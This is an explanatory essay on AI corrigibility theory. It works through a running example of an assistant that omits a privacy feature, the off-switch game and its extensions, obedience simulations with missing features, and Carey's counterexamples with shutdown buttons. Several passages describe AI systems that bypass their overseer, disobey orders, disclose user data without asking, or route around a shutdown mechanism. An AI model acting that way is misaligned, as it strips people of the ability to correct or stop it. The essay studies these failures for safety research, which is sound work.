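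In their example, a model assumes that observations have variance 1 when the real variance is σ². The half-width of its 95% interval is 1.96/√n, but it should be 1.96σ/√n. Depending on σ, the interval can contain the best-fitting value almost always or almost never. Suppose our assistant also assumed that ratings have variance 1 around its predictions, when the real variance is 7.75. After 10,000 ratings, it would calculate a standard error of 0.01, although the standard deviation of its estimate across datasets would be 0.028. Its 95% interval would contain even the wrong answer, 2.5, only 52% of the time.

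The usual correction is the sandwich standard error, which takes its name from the form of the formula:

$$\text{variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, V^{-1} M V^{-1}$$

V is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at the best-fitting weight, and M is the actual variance of its slope across observations. In a correct model the two are equal, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Here V is 1 and M is 7.75, so the corrected standard error is √(7.75/10,000), or 0.028. This accurately measures how much the estimate would vary, but the interval is still centred on 2.5, which is 54 standard errors from the true weight instead of 150.

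*On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012) observes that when a model is nearly correct, the ordinary standard errors are nearly correct, so the robust correction is unlikely to help much. When an omitted feature has shifted the estimated weight, the correction gives a good margin of error around a biased estimate.

Making the system learn more slowly has the same limitation. An α-posterior raises the probability of the data to a power α below 1, so each observation counts for less. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) assumes that such a posterior still concentrates around the best-fitting value. For the assistant that assumed a variance of 1, setting α to 0.13 would correct the posterior's width but leave its centre at 2.5.

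### When false certainty sets in, and when it doesn't

The assistant becomes confident in the wrong answer after only 14 ratings. By then, 1.96 standard errors come to less than the bias of 1.5, so a 95% interval centred on 2.5 excludes the true value of +1. A smaller bias would take more ratings to have this effect. For example, if disclosure fell by only 0.05 for each unit of time saved, the bias would be 0.15, and the interval would exclude +1 after about 1,700 ratings. A system with a very large dataset can therefore be confident in the wrong answer even when the bias is small.

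A good prior delays the error but does not prevent it, unless the prior gives no probability to weights near 2.5. Suppose the assistant starts out almost sure of the right answer, with a prior centred on +1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After 775 ratings, the prior and the data have equal influence and the estimate is 1.75. After 10,000 ratings, the estimate is 2.39, with a standard deviation of 0.027.

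The best-fitting weight can change if the mix of plans changes. Buja and colleagues, in *Models as Approximations*, stress that the slopes in a misspecified regression depend on how the included features are distributed. If nine tenths of the ratings came from plans where disclosure falls with time saved (slope -0.5) and one tenth from plans where it rises (slope +0.5), the pooled slope would be -0.4 and the posterior would concentrate around 2.2. With half from each, the two biases would cancel and the posterior would concentrate around the true weight. The posterior ends up narrow in every case, and a stable correlation keeps it around the same wrong number.

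Highly correlated features make the assistant slower to become certain of a wrong answer, but only for some questions. Suppose time and cost had a correlation of 0.99 in training, with disclosure still depending only on time. The data would barely separate the two weights, so the assistant would need about fifty times as many ratings to estimate either one as precisely as it could with uncorrelated features. After a hundred ratings, its 95% interval for the weight on time would run from about -1.4 to 6.4, which is suitably wide. But it would already be sure of the sum of the two weights. For a plan that saves one unit of time and costs one unit of money, the user's true value is 0 if disclosure is unchanged, while the assistant's estimate would be 1.5, with a standard error of 0.28. We therefore need to check the uncertainty of the score used to choose between plans, which can be small even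 when the individual weights are very uncertain.

Ties between hypotheses usually don't protect the assistant from becoming certain of a wrong answer. Suppose it could consider only weights of 2 and 3 for time. Both are equally far from 2.5, so neither gains on average, and the log odds drift up and down at random. After 10,000 ratings, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 36. In roughly nine cases out of ten, the assistant would be more than 99% sure of one weight or the other, and chance would decide which. Berk warned of this kind of behaviour in showing that a wrong model's posterior need not converge to anything.

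The calculations so far also assume that the assistant's actions don't affect the data it receives. In practice, its weights affect which plans it proposes and so which plans the user rates. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents in this position and notes that their actions sometimes never settle. Our assistant might propose quick, intrusive plans, get bad ratings and lower its weight on time. It might then return to plans in which time and disclosure move in opposite directions, and learn the high weight again.

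### Predicting what people do without knowing what they want

A model can also leave out a feature of the person, such as what they know. In an AI Alignment Forum post on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour), Steinhardt and Evans argue that a model can predict behaviour accurately and still infer the wrong values. Because the data show actions but not values, training corrects mistakes about values only when they cause bad predictions.

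One example is a person who travels to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk, because nobody who wanted a drink would knowingly go to a closed café. The omitted variable is the person's belief about the opening hours. If many newcomers made the same mistake, the system would become more certain that people enjoy walking to closed cafés.

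Steinhardt and Evans also show in a simulation how quickly confidence can build. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that matters to her, and she puts it off until the last day. One model assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the work costs. When she finally does the task, its estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it can explain the whole sequence only as a great deal of noise. A second model also allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate costs. In this case, the extra hypothesis keeps the model appropriately cautious, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

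Adding a hypothesis may not always be enough. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but small mistakes elsewhere could bring it below 99%, making it less accurate than the wrong model. This risk is smaller in the running example, because adding disclosure would cut the average squared error from 7.75 to 1. The correct model is at risk of predicting less accurately mainly when the missing consideration rarely changes what people do.

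Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is full of detail, so a model that understood someone's goal would also predict finer points of how that person works. They call the objection reasonable but point out that language models that ignored grammatical tree structure had predicted better than those that included it.

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate their most ambitious claim with Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his actions in a wide range of circumstances, including hypothetical ones, but it may still be false. If so, even unlimited data from every possible situation would not reveal his values. This problem goes beyond omitted-variable bias, which the right data could expose. The claim depends on the view that a person's values can differ from what they would choose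 in almost any situation. People who accept this need some other evidence of values, and Steinhardt and Evans mention choices made after careful reflection as one candidate.

### Small errors in the link between values and behaviour

The Boltzmann rule and its alternatives can also misdescribe how people act on their values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in such a rule are harmless when data are unlimited. In its framework, the person's behaviour follows one rule, but the system assumes another and settles on a reward function that would have produced the observed behaviour under the assumed rule.

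The Boltzmann model learns a reward with the right optimal policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation) provided that the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Ranking all policies correctly is a stricter requirement, and the only error the model then tolerates is a wrong human noise level. This is consistent with the earlier result that an error of scale doesn't change rankings. A model that assumes people never make mistakes tolerates no errors at all. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor (the number that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later) or wrong assumptions about what the person's actions lead to.

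The 2023 analysis counts a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so a small mistake might still do only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, largely rule this out. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in reverse, and about 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong by any amount, there is no guarantee that the learned reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one.

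An example adapted from theirs shows why. A traveller can go straight to a destination or pass through a stop on the way. Anna and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.95 and the same reward function, except that Ben gets a bonus of 950 for reaching the stop and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For Ben, the bonus and penalty cancel, since 950 - 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so he behaves exactly as Anna does. A system that assumes a discount factor of 0.94 must therefore learn the same reward for both. But at 0.94, Ben's bonus and penalty add 950 - 0.94 × 1,000 = 10 in favour of the stop, so the two true rewards can rank the routes differently, and the learned reward cannot match both. Scaling up the bonus and penalty together makes the gap as wide as we like, even though the error in the discount factor is only 0.01.

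Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour itself. Someone with a very faint preference for tea and someone with a very faint preference for coffee will both choose almost at random, so a tiny error in recording their choices could make one look like the other. They concede that this case alone isn't very worrying, because one could exclude such faint rewards. But their theorem shows that setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't solve the problem, since a reward function can contain large numbers that mostly cancel, as Ben's does.

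These are worst-case results. A single pair of reward functions like Anna's and Ben's is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if such pairs are rare and most people's values would be learned almost correctly. The results also describe the limit of unlimited data, not how confident a system would be before reaching it. The theorems about discounting and the effects of actions concern sequences of decisions, so they don't apply to an assistant that learns from one-off comparisons between finished plans.

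The 2024 analysis assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, which is its most important limit for omitted features. All of the damage it describes comes from the behaviour rule, and an omitted feature would add its own bias. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidates to plausible reward functions might rule out cases like Ben's, but they caution that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. If the designer leaves out disclosure, the set does not contain it.

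## From a value estimate to a decision to act or to ask

After a hundred ratings, the assistant is almost certain that the intrusive plan is good. This mistake does no harm if the assistant shows the user the plan first and the user stops it. Whether the assistant has a reason to ask depends on the plan's score, how sure the assistant is of that score, and how well it expects the user to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine these three factors in a small game.

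### The off-switch game

The players are a human and a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for the human. The robot is considering a plan worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling an off switch). It can ask, by proposing the plan and waiting for an answer. Or it can stop by switching itself off, which is worth 0.

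| Robot's move | If the human would allow the plan | If the human would veto it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Ask | U | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

For our assistant, acting means arranging the new plan and stopping means keeping the alternative, so U is the difference in value between the two. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, the incentive to defer is

$$D = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}$$

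A rational human allows the plan when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative. In that case the formula becomes

$$D = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

Neither term can be negative, so a robot never does worse by asking a rational human. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, D is positive and asking is better than any other option. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the plan is worth +5 and a 10% chance that it is worth -5. Acting has an expected value of 4. Asking has an expected value of 4.5, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad, so D is 0.5.

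Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The veto is useful because it depends on U. If the robot treated the off switch as a random event unrelated to U, asking could never beat the better of acting and stopping.

### A human who makes mistakes

The next step is to let the human make errors, using the Boltzmann rule with the alternative fixed at 0, so that π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(-U/β)), where β is the human noise level. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

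$$D = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is about the plan's value. E[π'(U)] is the human's average responsiveness, or how much the chance of approval rises when the plan's value rises a little. Their product is the benefit of asking, which is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's answer depends closely on the plan's value.

C is a correction, in which the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot favours the plan, a correction is a veto. The second term is therefore what the robot would expect to lose from corrections if they were unrelated to U. A very noisy human lowers D because their answers carry little information about U. D is also lower when the robot can already predict the human's answer.

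If a robot is certain about U, the variance is zero and only the loss remains. If it is sure that the plan is worth +4 and the human's noise level is 1, it expects a mistaken veto 1.8% of the time, and D is -0.07. A robot with no uncertainty about U is therefore willing to ask only if it thinks the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

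The result does not depend on normally distributed beliefs or Boltzmann errors, which only simplify the algebra. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces any belief and any pattern of human error to five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. Asking is therefore better than acting when the expected harm prevented by correct vetoes is greater than the expected benefit lost to mistaken ones.

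### Why a designer can't simply add uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making a system very unsure of everything in order to raise D, which grows with the variance. They simulate a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The robot gets a noisy estimate of what the customer wants, and the designer can make it treat that estimate as noisier than it is. The robot's incentive to ask grows with its uncertainty, but the average value it produces is highest when its uncertainty is what correct Bayesian updating would give, and falls if the designer adds more.

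A system that is overconfident in its value estimates is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective. A robot that ignores good evidence can't tell which of its possible plans to propose. This problem gets worse as the number of plans grows, so incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

This advice is hard to follow when the model omits a feature. The designer needs to give the assistant the right amount of uncertainty, but the assistant's posterior comes from correct Bayesian updating within its hypothesis space, and the designer cannot tell from the posterior that it should be wider.

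### What the assistant calculates

We can now work out D for the intrusive plan. The assistant learned from ratings, scores the plan at +4 and, for now, assumes the user is rational. The plan saves two units of time and costs one unit of money, so the variance of its score is 2² + 1² = 5 times the variance of a single weight, or 38.75/n after n ratings.

After 10 ratings, the standard deviation is 1.97. A rational human's approval jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so the average responsiveness is the height of the assistant's belief curve at zero. The benefit term is 0.100. The chance of a veto is 2.1%, so the loss term is 4 × 0.021 = 0.084. Their difference, D, is about 0.015. After 100 ratings, the standard deviation is 0.62, zero is more than six standard deviations from the mean, and D is about 6 × 10⁻¹².

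The true benefit of asking is 8 in both cases, because a user who understood the plan would veto it and avoid a loss of 8. The assistant underestimates this benefit by a factor of about 500 after 10 ratings and about a trillion after 100.

Now suppose that asking makes the user worse off by 0.01, the value of a hundredth of a unit of time. After 10 ratings the assistant asks, since the benefit of asking, 0.015, is more than 0.01. After 100 it discloses the data without asking. It switches at the 12th rating, when its 95% interval for the weight on time would typically still include the true value of +1. The assistant can therefore stop asking before its posterior excludes the truth.

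A small penalty for asking is realistic. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that someone has to listen to each proposal and think about it while the machine waits. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a machine serves preferences that only the human knows.) The paper describes a household robot that stops to ask whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug or touch a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless, so the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

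*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule that a system should hand a decision to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. These are not necessarily the cases where the system is most uncertain. The rule is sensible, but our assistant would apply it using an expected loss that leaves out disclosure.

### Three ways an omission lowers the incentive

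We can trace the effect of a missing feature by putting the biased weights and apparent noise from the earlier calculations into the off-switch formula. The result is derived from the literatures on omitted variables and deference, not from an experiment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave misspecified models to future work.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The second row keeps the standard errors but uses the right weights on time and cost. The last two rows assume that the user's errors are normally distributed with the given standard deviation.

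| What the assistant assumes | D after 10 ratings | D after 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Score +4, rational user | 0.015 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Score +1, rational user | 0.38 | 0.014 |
| Score +4, rational user, hidden value counted as uncertainty | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Score +4, user's noise 1 (the true level) | -0.004 | -0.001 |
| Score +4, user's noise 2.78 (the apparent level) | -0.25 | -0.30 |

**The mean is biased.** The inflated weight on time moves the score from +1 to +4, and after 10 ratings this alone cuts D from 0.38 to 0.015. With a rational user, D falls as the score moves away from zero in either direction, because the assistant then considers a veto less likely to change its decision. Bias can also raise D. A plan that saves one unit of time and costs three units of money would score -2 with the right weights but -0.5 with the biased ones, so the bias would make the assistant more willing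 to ask.

**The variance is too small.** The posterior covers uncertainty about the weights on time and cost but not about what else the plan might contain. If the assistant counted the 6.75 of variance from disclosure as unobserved value, D would be 0.08 after 100 ratings and would never fall below 0.07, however many more ratings it received. The assistant would keep asking if the penalty for asking were 0.01.

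"Too small" here means too small for the size of the error. A low D is dangerous only when the score is wrong. A complete model's posterior would be even narrower, but centred on the right value. An assistant that recorded disclosure would soon be nearly certain that the plan was worth -8. Its D would also be tiny, and it would drop the plan without asking, as the user would want.

**The user seems more error-prone than they are.** The assistant counts reactions to disclosure as noise, so it estimates the user's noise at 2.78 instead of 1. If it assumes that vetoes are as noisy as ratings, then after 100 ratings it expects the user to reject a plan like this one about 8% of the time, almost always by mistake. With the true noise level, it would expect a veto 0.03% of the time. D falls to -0.30, so the assistant would rather act than ask even if asking took no time or effort.

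The apparent noise also makes a veto weaker evidence. Suppose the assistant is comparing two hypotheses, that a plan is worth +4 and that it is worth -4. A single veto multiplies the odds in favour of -4 by more than 30,000 if the user's noise is 1, but only by about 12 if it is 2.78. In a comment on the post with Freedman, Gleave describes a machine convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the machine may infer that they are biased against admitting to plain tastes.

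An assistant trained on choices has the same problem in a different form. A probit model fixes the noise at 1 and shrinks the score to 1.44, which leaves the ratio of score to noise unchanged. With plenty of data, D is again negative. Where D is positive, the shrinkage makes it smaller in the assistant's units, so a fixed penalty for asking is larger relative to D.

The three effects can occur separately. If disclosure were uncorrelated with time, the weights learned from ratings would be unbiased, but the assistant would still ignore the hidden part of each plan's value and wrongly treat the user's reasons as errors.

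### False certainty alone does not cause disobedience

If asking has no downside and the assistant believes the user is rational, it never expects deferring to be worse than acting, no matter how wrong its score is or how narrow its posterior. Even after 10,000 ratings, it would have nothing to gain by bypassing the user. Being confidently wrong makes the assistant indifferent to the user's judgement, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to act alone.

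Even a very low rate of human error can make the assistant prefer to act without asking. Suppose asking takes no time or effort, and the user always vetoes bad plans but occasionally vetoes a good one. After 10 ratings, the assistant prefers to ask only if it thinks the user wrongly rejects fewer than about one good plan in 260. After 100 ratings, the limit is about one in 650 billion. No realistic model of a person would assume so few mistakes, so the theorem that assumes a rational human gives little protection once the posterior is narrow.

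Freedman and Gleave show that the guarantee can also fail when the game has more than one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth -1 and +1. A robot that proposes the bad action and is ordered to shut down does better by staying on to try the other one. Letting the human also answer "wait" restores the incentive to obey, because a human who sees a better option ahead can give that answer, so an order to shut down means there isn't one.

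The human must also know enough about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a rational human and an AI system that each see only part of the situation. In one example, the human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is for 1.0 or 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely.

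| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and veto it on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which yields 1.75. So the AI has a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. Giving the person more information does not always help and sometimes makes the AI defer less. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the analysis to a human who privately knows their preferences and an AI that privately knows how good its proposals are.

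This condition matters for our assistant, which has no record of disclosure and so can't mention it in a proposal. A user who sees only "saves two units of time, costs one" may well approve. Asking prevents the harm only if the user can learn from another source what the plan discloses.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) calls for a system that accepts redirection even when its own code contains errors, and the game does not provide this.

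### Learning the preferences inside the game

The original game takes the robot's belief about U as given. Benavoli and colleagues rebuild it so that the robot learns this belief from data. They also object to the version by Wängberg and colleagues, in which an irrational human is one who minimises their own utility and the robot learns nothing about preferences.

Their version is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The human's private information is a utility function together with the random errors that affect their choices. The message is a set of recorded preferences. The robot uses a Gaussian process to learn a probability distribution over utility functions from these preferences. This is the same method that produces the flexible curves in their risotto example. The robot then compares a new option with the status quo and decides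 whether to implement the new option, do nothing or defer. If it defers, the human chooses whichever option looks better to them, given those errors.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a result for each combination of human and robot.

| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot has uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Error-prone human | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least that of acting and of doing nothing |

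Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to an error-prone human. In the bottom-right case, whether to defer depends on how large the uncertainty is relative to the score and the human's noise, as in the formula for D. If the value of the status quo is fixed at zero, their expression gives the same figures as the last two rows of our table. The overall conclusion also holds for a human who makes no random errors but can't tell apart two options of similar value.

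In their model, a robot without uncertainty knows the human's utility perfectly, because both players share the same correct prior. But they note that the results depend only on whether the robot's posterior has shrunk to a single utility function, so a robot that is certain of the wrong function has just as little reason to defer.

They then add a cost that grows with the length of the human's message and applies again when the robot defers. With this cost, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role shouldn't penalise communication with the robot.

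Benavoli and colleagues tested this with real learning methods in 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences and then decided whether to defer. Robots that used one of three approximations to the full posterior made similar decisions and deferred in some cases. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, and the paper compares this robot to an ordinary neural network. A reward model that outputs one score per answer would have the same problem if a system used it to decide when to ask. The simulations drew their utility functions from a Gaussian process, the kind of model the robots used for learning, so they don't test what happens when a feature is missing.

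*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a case in which a person's reasons can look like mistakes. A fully rational person has two separate utilities, such as convenience and privacy, and may have no settled way to trade them off when one option is better for convenience and the other for privacy. If a questionnaire forces a choice, the person weighs the two slightly differently each time and sometimes reverses their answer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot will model this person as error-prone. The apparent noise is proportional to the gap between the options' difference on one utility and their difference on the other, so it is greatest when the two utilities conflict strongly.

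Here the cause is weights that really do vary from choice to choice, not an omitted feature, whereas our user weighs disclosure the same way every time. The effect on deference is similar. A robot that is certain of its estimate will avoid a person's supervision even though the person has made no mistakes. The proposed remedy, letting people say that two options are incomparable, would not help our assistant, because its user can compare the plans.

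Benavoli and colleagues leave open how their results depend on the prior, which a real robot and a real human are unlikely to share. An omitted feature is a severe case of this mismatch, because the robot's prior assigns zero probability to the human's actual utility function.

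## Simulations of obedience with missing and with extra features

We can use the incentive D to predict whether a system would ask before acting, but not what it will do once a person has given an order that it scores badly. Milli and colleagues simulated that situation and varied the number of features available to the system, so theirs is the most direct test of how missing features affect obedience.

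### A robot that may refuse orders

In each round, the robot can take any of ten actions, and each action has ten features. The human, who knows their own ten weights, orders the robot to take one. The robot updates its estimate of the weights and takes the action that scores highest under that estimate, which may not be the one the human ordered. The rounds are independent, so the robot has no reason to experiment. The simulation draws the human's weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run, and every action's features from the same distribution in each round. The human follows the Boltzmann rule with a noise level of 2.

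Obedience is the probability that the robot takes the ordered action. The autonomy advantage, A, is the expected true value of the robot's action minus that of the ordered action. A robot that always obeys has an A of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey for A to be positive.

Suppose a person's ten weights are all +1 or -1. The best of ten random actions is worth about 4.87 to them on average, but the action they order is worth only about 3.45 because they make mistakes. A perfect robot could therefore gain at most about 1.4 per round by overruling them.

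Milli and colleagues prove that A is never negative if the robot's posterior is correct. The robot has taken the order into account, and obeying is still one of its options, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected value. If the human never errs, this robot always obeys. Any learner whose estimates converge on the true weights eventually reaches the largest possible A, and by then it follows an order only when the order is the best action. When Milli and colleagues tried noise levels from 1 to 10, A ended up higher with noisier people but took longer to reach that level, because each order revealed less about what the person wanted.

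### What the robot loses when features are missing

Milli and colleagues next varied the number of features the robot records from 1 to 20. The human's orders depend on ten features, so a robot that records fewer is missing some of them, while one that records more also has random numbers that the human doesn't care about. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood.

When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it would have been with the right ones. A could also be negative, meaning that people would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret".

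The simulation draws all features independently, so a missing feature is uncorrelated with the recorded ones and does not cause omitted-variable bias. As with the choice data earlier, the omission causes only an error of scale, so after enough orders the robot ranks actions correctly on the features it records. It still does badly because it has no information about the missing features.

We can calculate how badly for the person with weights of +1 and -1, assuming the robot has seen unlimited orders.

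| Features the robot records | Average value of its action | A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.87 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 4.35 | +0.9 |
| 6 | 3.77 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 3.44 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 3.08 | -0.4 |
| 2 | 2.18 | -1.3 |

This robot does better than it would by following the person's orders even when it is missing four out of ten features, and it does equally well when it is missing five. If the person made fewer mistakes, their orders would be harder to improve on, so the robot would lose its advantage with fewer features missing.

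An order is also evidence about the hidden features of the action the person chose, because the person took those features into account. A robot that knew its model was missing features could use that evidence. The simulated robot can use the order only to update its estimates of the weights on the features it knows about, and after a hundred orders, one more barely changes those estimates.

In our running example, the missing feature correlates with a recorded one, so we can separate the effects of the bias and the lost information. Suppose the user orders either a plan or its alternative, based on the difference between their true values plus noise with variance 1. The table shows A per decision for an assistant that follows its own score instead of the user's order.

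| Slope of disclosure on time in the new plans | A, learned weights (2.5 and -1) | A, correct weights (1 and -1) | A, complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 (as in training) | -0.37 | -0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0 | -0.75 | -0.70 | +0.06 |
| +0.5 | -1.10 | -0.92 | +0.06 |

Most of the loss comes from the assistant having no feature for disclosure. The biased weights reduce the loss slightly while the old correlation holds and add 0.18 to it when the correlation reverses. Correcting the bias without adding the feature would therefore leave the assistant worse than its user in every row. The values in the table are averages over ordinary plans, but if the user vetoes the intrusive plan and the assistant goes ahead anyway, A for that decision is -8.

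### Why extra features made the robot more obedient

A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with exactly the right features. Its autonomy advantage, A, was still positive and still converged to its maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

A robot with extra features obeys more often because its model can explain more of the human's orders. The robot can follow an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. Suppose three actions have two features each, with values (-1, -1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action strictly better than both others, so the robot will not take it however often the human orders it.

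With ten actions and a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be the best. An order unrelated to the feature would be for one of those two only one time in five. With nine or more features and ten random actions, every action is the best under some set of weights. Additional features let the robot fit longer runs of past orders, including the human's mistakes.

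The robot with extra features is therefore more obedient early on because it overfits. As orders accumulate, the weights on the extra features shrink towards zero, and obedience falls to the same level as with the right features. Someone who tested the robot only in its first few rounds would overestimate its later obedience.

These runs added surplus features to a model that was already complete. If we gave our assistant ten irrelevant features, it would still have no feature for disclosure. It would take longer to become sure that the user values time at 2.5, but would end up just as sure. The simulation does support the claim that a missing feature does permanent harm, whereas a surplus one does harm only while the robot is learning. But adding features helps only if one of them is the missing one or a proxy for it.

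### Two learners, one order

The missing-feature simulations used only the maximum-likelihood learner. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal Bayesian robot, which acts on its posterior mean, can behave differently.

Suppose an assistant assigns a 90% probability that its user's weight on time is +1 and a 10% probability that it is -1. Its first order is to take the slower of two plans that differ by one unit of time. The maximum-likelihood learner ignores the prior, concludes that the weight is -1 because that explains the order better, and obeys. With a noise level of 1, the Bayesian learner still gives +1 a probability of 77%, so it treats the order as a probable mistake and takes the faster plan.

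More generally, the maximum-likelihood robot will follow a human's first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would. This requires a cap on the size of its weights, because after a single order larger weights always fit better. The Bayesian robot may not follow the order even then, because a strong enough prior can outweigh it.

The two learners also respond differently when they assume the wrong noise level for the human. If the Bayesian assistant in the example assumed a noise level of 0.25 instead of 1, the probability it assigns to +1 would fall to 14% and it would obey. The same mistake only changes the scale of the maximum-likelihood learner's estimates and doesn't affect its decisions. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the cruder learner.

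Milli and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood robot, which limits what their simulation can show. That robot does not show one of the effects that lowered D, in which a missing feature makes the user look more error-prone. A Bayesian robot with the same missing features might be even less obedient, but they did not report that comparison.

### The first-order test

Milli and colleagues turn the maximum-likelihood robot's early obedience into a test for missing features:

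1. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever it estimates.
2. It takes each of those orders separately, fits weights to that order alone, and checks whether it would have followed the order.
3. If the share it would have followed is not close to 100%, the robot concludes that its features are probably wrong and obeys every order from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimates.

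In the simulation, a robot with missing features had a higher A with this test than without it. A robot with no missing features eventually reached the same A either way, despite the ten obedient rounds. Milli and colleagues don't know of a similarly simple test for the Bayesian robot, which might refuse the first order because of its prior.

The test can detect a missing feature only if some orders are impossible to explain without it. With ten random actions, a robot that records nine of the ten relevant features can explain any single order, so it passes every time. Missing one feature does little harm if all ten matter equally, but the missing feature could matter most.

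Our assistant would also pass the test, because it chooses between only two plans at a time. If the plans differ in time, a positive weight on time favors one and a negative weight favors the other. A user who rejects a quick, intrusive plan therefore appears to dislike saving time. The next order might imply the opposite, but the test examines each order separately and would not detect the contradiction. The test is therefore best suited to a system that has many options and records few features. Tests for physical robots, covered later, use richer signals than a single choice.

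### Carey's counterexamples

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey objects that all these results assume that too much of the robot's software is correct. The paper modifies Milli and colleagues' game so that the robot's reward formula can contain an error the robot doesn't know about.

The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or -50, with equal probability, and the human knows which value the risky action has. In 90% of cases the robot has the right formula and can learn from the human's order. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it score the -50 version at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says.

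The sign error and the bad version coincide 5% of the time, and each time the human loses 50. That alone lowers the average by 2.5, and no outcome in the game is worth more than 2. Even if the human and the robot do everything else perfectly, the average is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05$$

so every possible policy for the human loses on average.

Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown button.

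| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the human come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | No |
| The robot is hard-coded to obey the button | Shuts down | Yes, for example by 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can go round the place where the button works | Goes round it | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | No, because the working robot shuts down too |
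| As above, with a shutdown reward equal to what it expects from carrying on | Shuts down if going round costs a little, avoids the button if it gains a little | Only in the first case |

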